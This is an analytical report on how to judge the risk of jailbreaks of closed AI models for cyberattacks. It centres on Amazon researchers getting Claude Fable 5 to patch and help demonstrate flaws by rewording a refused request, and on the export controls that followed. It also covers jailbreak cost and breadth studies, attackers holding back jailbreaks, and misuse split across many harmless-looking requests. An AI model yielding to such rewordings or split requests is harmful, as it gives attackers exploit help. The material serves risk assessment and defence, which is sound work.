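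A jailbreak might shorten the lag between closed and open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects Kimi K3's weak cyber results with allegations that Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. If the allegations are true, safeguards that stop a closed model from writing exploits also keep exploits out of the training data of models distilled from it, and a lasting jailbreak could help those models catch up sooner. This is conjecture, but if it is right, a jailbreak could raise the open-weight baseline as well as give attackers capabilities beyond it.

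AISI considers the lag valuable because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws before similar capabilities are available without safeguards. A bypass that becomes public in a model's first week takes away that time, but the same bypass eight months later may give attackers nothing they couldn't already get from an open-weight model.

### Small steps and safety rules

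Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 trained not to refuse, which stood in for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. The open-weight model looked less worrying against this baseline of a jailbroken closed model. The open-weight argument reverses the comparison, using open-weight models as the baseline that makes a jailbreak look less worrying. Each comparison can be accurate at the time, but making one after the other can justify first releasing the open-weight model and then neglecting the jailbreak.

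Wallace and colleagues saw part of this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because many small increases can add up. Suppose each release scores three points higher on a hacking test than the best free model already available, and each developer regards three points as negligible. After ten releases, the best free model scores 30 points higher.

Some developers have written such comparisons into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that relaxing the safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's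 Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had already created a serious risk without equivalent ones. Later versions of either document may differ.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk sets some limit on the gradual increase that Wallace and colleagues describe, but the company itself judges whether the condition is met. Governments could track overall risk instead. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently not of open-weight ones, so it leaves out the models that set the baseline.

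### What blocking costs defenders

Supporters of the open-weight argument reply that safeguards have drawbacks even when they work. If a criminal can get the same help from GLM-5.3, a classifier that blocks the request on a closed model mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, ran into this problem when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models. The safeguards on leading American models blocked the work, so the company used GLM-5.2.

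The example also shows a limit to the reply, because Hugging Face did get the help it needed. If an open-weight model is a full substitute for attackers, it should be one for defenders too, so blocking the request does little good or harm. Blocking does more harm to defenders who can't switch easily, such as a small hospital without suitable hardware or a company that doesn't allow its staff to use Chinese models, a restriction criminals don't face.

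Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and argues that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all. He says hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware groups can. Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first and holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after that. Two weeks is also little time for a hospital that takes months to install updates.

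Both men's arguments apply more directly to the release of open-weight models than to jailbreaks. An assessor can judge a jailbreak task by task. Blocking a closed model from explaining a published Firefox fix would hinder Firefox's own developers and barely slow an attacker who has GLM-5.3 and $1,000. Delivering the update to users sooner after publishing the fix would protect them better. Where open-weight models still fail, as on long attacks against well-defended networks, a closed model's safeguards withhold help that attackers can't yet get from a model they download.

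## The dispute over the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and the US government drew opposite conclusions from the Amazon researchers' report. Anthropic compared the findings with what other models could do, while officials were more worried about the capability behind Fable 5's safeguards. The report has not been published. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

### From release to return

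Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share its findings, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered non-citizens living in the US, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan,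 2026) calls this the first time the US had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1.

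The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned only a "national security threat". In both accounts, the government made a demand and Anthropic did not comply. They differ on how much the company knew, which matters because a developer can't judge the marginal risk of a bypass that nobody has described to it.

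Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complains that the government had offered only verbal evidence, but it also says that by that evening the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

It is also unclear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. Nolan cites an unnamed source in Politico who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes a WIRED reporter as saying that Amazon found the bypass during regular tests. Amazon itself said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

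### What the researchers did

The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic privately gave her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report.

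By her account, the researchers used open-source code with flaws that already had CVE numbers, and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review this code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to "fix this code" instead, Fable 5 produced patches. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

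Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that someone could turn such scripts into proof-of-concept code in several stages. She said the Amazon report discussed no new flaws in real software. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the researchers found flaws in at least four pieces of software.

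The patches could help an attacker in the same way that published security fixes can. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a name longer than 100 characters, and the patch makes it reject such names. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see that long names cause trouble. A script that tests the patch has to enter a long name, so it will crash the old version. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in other people's code. The attacker would still have to turn a crash into control of the machine, then carry out the rest of the attack.

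Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. Moussouris puts more emphasis on the researchers' manual work. The two descriptions may refer to the same result, since a test for a patch and a simple proof of concept can be almost identical. But they don't establish how much of the demonstration came from the model and how much came from people who already knew where the flaws were. A beginner would need the model to do most of this work, while an expert might save time even with a rough lead.

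Moussouris says what the researchers found "is not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need to be able to ask a model for exactly this help. It was a bypass in the broad sense, since Fable 5 refused a request and then gave much the same information when asked in different words. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards should have blocked the behaviour, but places it within the safety margin and calls it a borderline case involving only routine defensive work.

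That description fits the patches better than the exploit demonstration. Anthropic categorizes exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers should block. The company can reasonably reply that a programmer needs some way to check a patch, but the demonstration is still the strongest support for the government's concern in the published accounts of the report.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

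During the suspension, Anthropic gave the tasks from the report to other models. It published the results on June 30.

| Models | Found the same flaws as Fable 5 | Produced the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Anthropic does not say | Yes |

Every model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no cyber capability unique to Mythos. It had already said in its first statement that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so restrictions on Anthropic's models did not limit access to it.

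If the results are right, the uplift on these tasks was zero for anyone who had one of the other models and knew how to use it.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. Its best models were offline, and the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) notes that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's post also leaves out the number of flaws, the exact prompts and the number of attempts each model had. Since the code and the report are unpublished, outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

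There are still good reasons to believe the main result. Current models routinely find published or deliberately planted flaws, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says that the capabilities in the report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Moussouris, who had read the report, wrote that other leading models would find the same bugs. Her review is useful evidence about what the researchers did, although Anthropic chose her as the reviewer and she has long opposed broad export controls on security tools. She spent years in a US expert group that renegotiated earlier international controls on "intrusion software", whose wording had accidentally covered defensive work.

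According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her may have worsened relations. Her politics have no bearing on whether the researchers used known flaws. Someone who had read the report could dispute her description of the experiment, but thezvi, writing a few days after the order, had not seen anyone do so.

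### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and former White House AI "czar", defended the order on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused.

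Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He said his account was what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

His argument works if the bypass gave access to the underlying model's full ability, but neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes anything close to that. Kahn notes that the technique did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, autonomously finding several flaws and chaining them into an attack.

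Officials also had an answer to Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5. One of them told Axios that the administration did not consider other models on the market national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same simple flaws hardly matters, because a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would release Mythos's greater abilities.

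The same view also partly answers Anthropic's warning that new releases would stop across the industry if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks. The official described a stricter rule only for models at or above the level of Mythos. But such a rule needs a published threshold, because AISI's tests had shown GPT-5.5 completing the same 32-step network as Mythos Preview, though less often.

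CyberScoop reports that the Amazon findings convinced officials that jailbreaks releasing dangerous capabilities were about to appear. This argument is easier to defend than the claim that the bypass itself was dangerous. As an invented example, suppose a full jailbreak of Fable 5 would lead to 5,000 extra successful attacks, and the report raised the estimated chance of one from 2% to 4%. The expected number of successful attacks would rise by 100, even if the technique in the report added none. A short suspension could then be worthwhile, depending on how much it hindered defenders. Officials have not published an estimate.

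How much the report reveals about Fable 5's most important safeguards depends on whether the model would have behaved differently if they were weak than if they were strong. A coding assistant should fix flawed code in either case, so the patches are little evidence of how well the model would resist a request for a chain of new exploits. The exploit demonstration is somewhat stronger evidence, because Anthropic meant to block exploit writing. But Haiku 4.5 managed the same demonstration, so it is still only weak evidence that users could get Fable 5 to write exploits that only Mythos could produce.

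Officials also criticised Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and dismissed the bypass as isolated. The source said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This complaint is reasonable, because a developer that has just learned of a bypass may not know how far it extends, and a pause of a day or two gives it time to find out. Even thezvi, who considered the order absurd, thought Anthropic should have taken the model down while it argued its case.

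### Jailbreaks and foreign users

In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason from Sacks. According to Dawn, he warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Export officials call this diversion. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times says that Lutnick gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary. Both reports can be true if the letter named a danger without offering evidence for it.

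The two dangers call for different remedies. Restricting access by nationality controls who can use a model, but it doesn't limit what those users can get from it, as fixing a jailbreak would. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign criminal could, and the letter as worded would not have restricted the American's access. Yet officials apparently wanted the model withdrawn completely. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the order meant that the model couldn't stay available.

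The partial return in June also makes more sense as a response to diversion. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, but only for organisations that the department had approved. Axios reports that Lutnick had considered the diversion risks and found the safeguards appropriate. An approved company can control who uses the model even if the model would answer almost anything.

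*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The article says it is unclear which group this was, how it got access and how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the bypass and the controls with the company.

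This story changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan reports a suspicion that the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, while Albergotti's article, as updated on June 13, mentions only access to Mythos. The difference matters for marginal risk because use of the jailbreak would be the first sign that an actual attacker wanted it. A group with direct access to Mythos would not have needed the jailbreak, so blocking it on Fable 5 would not have affected them.

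Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders had already gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach. thezvi cites reporting by The Verge that the Chinese-access story conflated the June dispute with a brief incident some weeks earlier. These reports don't rule out Chinese access, but there is no public evidence that a Chinese group used Amazon's technique.

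Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the government's most formal account of the order when he testified to Congress in July. He would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said that CAISI, the department's testing centre, was responsible for such assessments. Other agencies did not review the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

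If the government did its own evaluation before June 12, that evaluation might contain stronger evidence than the Amazon report. Kessler gave no results from one, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had tried the technique on difficult flaws or compared Fable 5 with other models.

Lawyers had separate doubts about the order. According to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreign user sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. Export-control specialists told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access. Their objection concerns the government's authority, so it would apply even if the bypass were extremely dangerous.

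### Easy flaws and hard ones

Anthropic's comparison used flaws that every model could find, so it can't show what the technique would have achieved on difficult software. The models may also have memorized the known flaws from their training data.

Supporters of the order could therefore say it did not matter that the demonstration was harmless. If a simple rewording gets past the classifier, it might work just as well on the source code of an important program with an undiscovered flaw. Fable 5 would then find and repair a flaw that no other public model could find, and the attacker would only have to look at the changes to the code to learn what the flaw was.

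thezvi accepts that this would be a good argument in many other cases, and proposes an experiment to test it in this one. The testers would choose valuable real software with an unpatched flaw that Mythos had found and exploited, but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know what or where the flaw was would try to exploit it with Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the person with Fable 5 did better, the technique would give uplift.

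The experiment would need several such flaws, repeated attempts and a run with Mythos 5 in place of the unguarded version. The Amazon researchers gave Mythos and an Opus model the same requests, so their report may contain part of this comparison, but on easier code.

An attacker who has found a flaw might still have most of the work left to do. Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to get from patches to test scripts, even for known flaws. A skilled exploit writer might gain a lot from learning where a new flaw is, but someone who couldn't write an exploit would have to get one from Fable 5, which might trigger the classifier again, or from another model.

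### The security professionals' letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed it by June 14, and nearly 150 by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories worked for companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Zoom.

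Kahn quotes the letter as saying that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The letter said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and a version of Kimi could review code in much the same way. It also warned against taking the best tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving.

The letter is good evidence that many professional network defenders thought the order was harmful. It provides little evidence about the bypass itself, because Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the report. Their claim about code review is consistent with Anthropic's comparison, but their broader claim that Mythos-class models aren't unique conflicts with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

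The signatories also had to argue that losing these models would seriously hurt defenders even though other models could do similar work. Both claims can be true if these models are somewhat better than the alternatives, or if large companies are slow to switch tools. But an advantage in finding flaws would also help an attacker with full access. The letter's argument is strongest for routine code review, because other models do it nearly as well and the safeguards had allowed little beyond it.

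### The retrained classifier

Before bringing Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model's output in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop reports the figure as 99.9%, which goes beyond Anthropic's claim and would mean a tenth as many failures as 99%.

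Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. She argues that any model able to repair insecure code must be able to find what is wrong with it, so users will always have some reasonable request that reveals flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* likewise notes that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities, and that the filter only detects the request and redirects it. Anthropic's figure doesn't test her claim, because it measures how often the classifier stops one technique, and a high blocking rate for the reported wording doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one.

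Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. An attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment after July 1 might therefore get the same information from the weaker model. The new classifier reduces marginal risk only where Fable 5 would find something Opus 4.8 would miss, and the published comparison includes no such case.

The classifier's extra false alarms could far outnumber the attempts at misuse it stops. Suppose programmers send a million coding and debugging requests a day and attackers send 100 using Amazon's technique. If the classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the programmers', it stops 99 attempts at misuse and an extra 5,000 legitimate requests. These figures are also invented, and Anthropic's announcement gives no rate for the additional false alarms.

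In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this is the harm she had predicted. Defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging, she writes, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also expects other American developers to make their filters oversensitive to avoid similar orders. Attackers can keep using foreign and open-weight models. Her account would be more convincing with measurements of how much slower defenders have become, since a programmer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets help from a capable model.

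Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Their judgement would matter because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, but Anthropic is the only source for it and doesn't describe the tests. Safeguards that are strong overall could also still have a weakness in one place.

The lifting of the controls doesn't settle whether the new classifier mattered. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying he withdrew them after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. By then, Anthropic had changed the classifier, but it had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks and staff for joint research, and had begun work with Amazon, Microsoft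 and Google on a common severity scale for jailbreaks. During the negotiations, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the dispute might simply need "an attitude fix" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The government has not said which of these changes persuaded it that the models were safe to release.

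## How broad a jailbreak is, what it costs and how long it lasts

Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do one kind of task, and Anthropic had trained a classifier against it within three weeks. A technique that unblocked every kind of cyber task and stayed secret for a year would be much more dangerous, even if the answers it produced were no better. In the formula for extra harm, greater breadth raises the share of attacks that succeed, and a lower cost raises the share of attackers who have the bypass. The formula gives harm per month, so the total also depends on how many months the bypass works.

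### Breadth and attacks with several steps

Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks that one technique unblocks. A minor jailbreak, which stays within the safety margin, unblocks none. A narrow harmful jailbreak might only unblock exploits for one type of flaw. Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity because they limit what the attacker can do. With a universal jailbreak, an attacker can use the same technique to find a flaw, exploit it, move through the network and steal data.

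Suppose an attack needs the model's help with five steps, and a jailbreak technique unblocks each step with a probability of 0.6. If the steps are independent, the technique unblocks all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ = 0.078). At a probability of 0.9 per step, it unblocks all five 59% of the time, so a 50% increase in the probability for each step makes a complete attack more than seven times as likely.

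In practice, the steps are rarely independent. The same classifier may check all five requests, so a technique that gets past it once may do so every time. In the extreme case, the technique works on either all five steps or none, and the attacker gets through 60% of the time. Attackers can also try again. If every try is independent, three tries at each step give the attacker about a 72% chance of getting through all five, although each failure gives the developer another opportunity to notice.

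An average success rate also doesn't show whether a jailbreak always fails on a particular step of an attack. If it unblocks each of four steps 75% of the time and never unblocks the fifth, the average is still 60%, but the attacker can't complete the attack with the model alone. An attacker who can do the fifth step unaided, or with an open-weight model, needs the jailbreak only for the other four, and it unblocks all four 32% of the time. Testers should therefore report which tasks a jailbreak unblocks as well as how many.

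Researchers also disagree about how broad a universal jailbreak has to be. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires it to work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity. A technique that only just meets that standard would work on all five requests in a five-step task 24% of the time, if each request succeeds or fails independently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds the condition that the answers must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

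### The price of an automated search

Timm and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California. In July 2026, they published a comparison of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for four closed models. They generated 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500 from the same techniques. They tried the attacks on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

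Testing every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, then on half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of the field's full set of 72. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
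|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $24. It also claims that finding an attack on Grok that worked in every field cost $58. The technical report doesn't support the $58 claim, because its totals include any jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and even the expert found none that was universal in biology.

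Expertise made a large difference against the weaker safeguards. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in some field, compared with 6% of the random ones. The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

They also don't show what the criminal would get for the money. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or gave any uplift. They tested the models in chat, without tools, whereas serious hacking usually takes an agent many steps. A cheap jailbreak of Grok or Gemini still matters when assessing a jailbreak of Fable 5, but the model that is cheaper to jailbreak belongs in the baseline only if it can do the same task.

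### Hours of expert work

AISI instead measures its own experts' effort. Some of the figures below come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the team that does this work.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time to a universal jailbreak | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| The same model on different subjects | About 10 minutes for other harmful subjects | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
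| Recent models from different companies, on biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly 40-fold increase in the time the tester needed. The tester used an already public attack on the earlier model but needed a new one for the later model. AISI expects that a novice would have taken far longer. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and with only two models, one lucky idea could change the ratio a great deal. The ratio also can't be applied to hacking, because it comes from tests on biological misuse, one of the subjects that companies safeguard most heavily. AISI notes that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to safeguard. Cybersecurity may therefore be harder, because defenders need much of the same help as attackers.

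More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes most of the improvement in resistance to companies' work on safeguards. A more capable model could be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that the weaker system monitoring it cannot.

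Seven hours of expert work costs $1,400 at $200 an hour, which is little protection against a profitable crime. The finder also pays only once, and can then share or sell the technique. If someone spent $14,000 finding a jailbreak and sold it to 100 criminals, each would need to pay only $140 to cover the cost. So even if few people can afford to find a jailbreak, many more may be able to use it.

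### What "none found" means

FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could have missed some. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers' techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 working combinations could remain.

The search also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because these cost more. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so their test is least informative about the two models that did best in it.

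Human testers have jailbroken models that this search failed to jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although AISI's experts had built one in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the teams may have tested different systems. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before launch. FAR.AI announced that Sol had resisted every attack in its test. Less than a week later, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave (2026), mentioned in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

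A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when the testers asked directly. An attacker would keep whatever worked best, including the direct request, so the average over all attacks understates the danger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is still vulnerable to jailbreaks, since Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of it to write many of their harmful requests.

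A better way to report such tests is to show how the chance of success grows with effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after an operation. It records how many strategies a tester tries before one works, and plots the share of harmful tasks unblocked after each additional strategy. A task on which no strategy works counts only as unbroken within the number of strategies tried. If testers eventually unblock 60% of tasks on each of two models, but need one strategy per task on the first and ten on the second, only the curves show the difference.

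### How long a jailbreak works

In the earlier example, a jailbreak adds 100 successful attacks a month. If the developer blocks it after three days, it adds about 10. If it works for a year, it adds 1,200, assuming the number of users stays the same.

A jailbreak's lifetime depends first on how soon the developer learns about it, whether from its own monitoring, a researcher's report or a public post. Stored conversations help the developer find out who has already used it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 records for 30 days, so it can search the past month for a newly reported technique but may find no trace of an intruder who finished six weeks earlier.

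Banning an account stops one attacker, at least until that person opens a new account, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else. Updating a classifier can block the jailbreak for all users at once, which is an advantage over ordinary software, where each owner has to install a patch.

A fix may also cover less than it seems to, because it can block a particular prompt within days but leave the idea behind it useful for years. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to fail because developers block prompts that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying ideas. Many of the adapted versions worked on Grok and Gemini.

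There is very little data on how quickly developers fix jailbreaks. In the Amazon case, Anthropic had reviewed the report by June 12 and announced the new classifier 18 days later, on June 30. But the model was offline throughout and the company was under unusual government pressure, so the figure is a poor guide to other cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the public can't see how quickly companies respond, and propose an independent organisation that would publish fix times for each model.

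Their own experience suggests that some reports get no substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the developer of Grok about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way of knowing.

Bounty programmes can shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working by rewarding people who report it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run them for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants have to sign agreements not to disclose their findings without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly allow a finder to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so the jailbreak may keep working on that model after the first company has fixed it.

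Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing such an agreement and can tell other affected developers about it. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, so a finder who wants money might earn more by selling to criminals. Anthropic has promised that staff will watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and that it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and Grok's developer exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

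### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

Using a jailbreak risks exposing it, so attackers can extend its life by holding it back. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some may be saving their best techniques for more capable models. A technique that earns a little today might earn much more on next year's model, if it still works.

The post's author puts this trade-off into a simple model. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value if it does work grows by one unit each time the capability of AI models doubles, which takes d months. The expected value of waiting w months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is:

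**Expected value = 2^(−w/h) × (1 + w/d)**

As the attacker waits, the first part shrinks and the second grows. The best wait is h/0.69 − d months, or zero if that is negative. The author sets d at 4.3 months, based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete.

| Time in which the chance that the jailbreak works halves | Best wait | Expected value, compared with using it now |
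|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

Faster repairs therefore make a jailbreak less valuable to an attacker who thinks this way, but they also encourage the attacker to use it at once, which gives the developer an earlier chance to notice it. If attackers expect a technique to last for years, an absence of known attacks is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because they may be holding it back.

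The post compares saved jailbreaks to the undisclosed software flaws that some groups stockpile. By one estimate, those flaws survive for a median of about five years. Jailbreaks probably don't last as long, because a developer can change a model's safeguards at any time and often replaces the model itself. The post gives no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are.

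The model also leaves out the attacker's other tools. If open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones and stay the same distance behind, a jailbroken closed model keeps the same advantage over the free alternative, and waiting only adds to the risk that the jailbreak stops working. Ordinary criminals may also need the money now. Saving a jailbreak makes more sense for an attacker who expects a closed model to pull ahead, as GPT-6 Astra did on AISI's hardest range.

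### Misuse spread over many requests

Some attackers can get what they need from many requests that each look harmless, so they don't need a jailbreak that unblocks a dangerous one. A classifier that judges one message at a time may let all of them through. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), which measures how much this tactic helps an attacker and how easily a developer can detect it. A stateful defence keeps track of a user's earlier requests.

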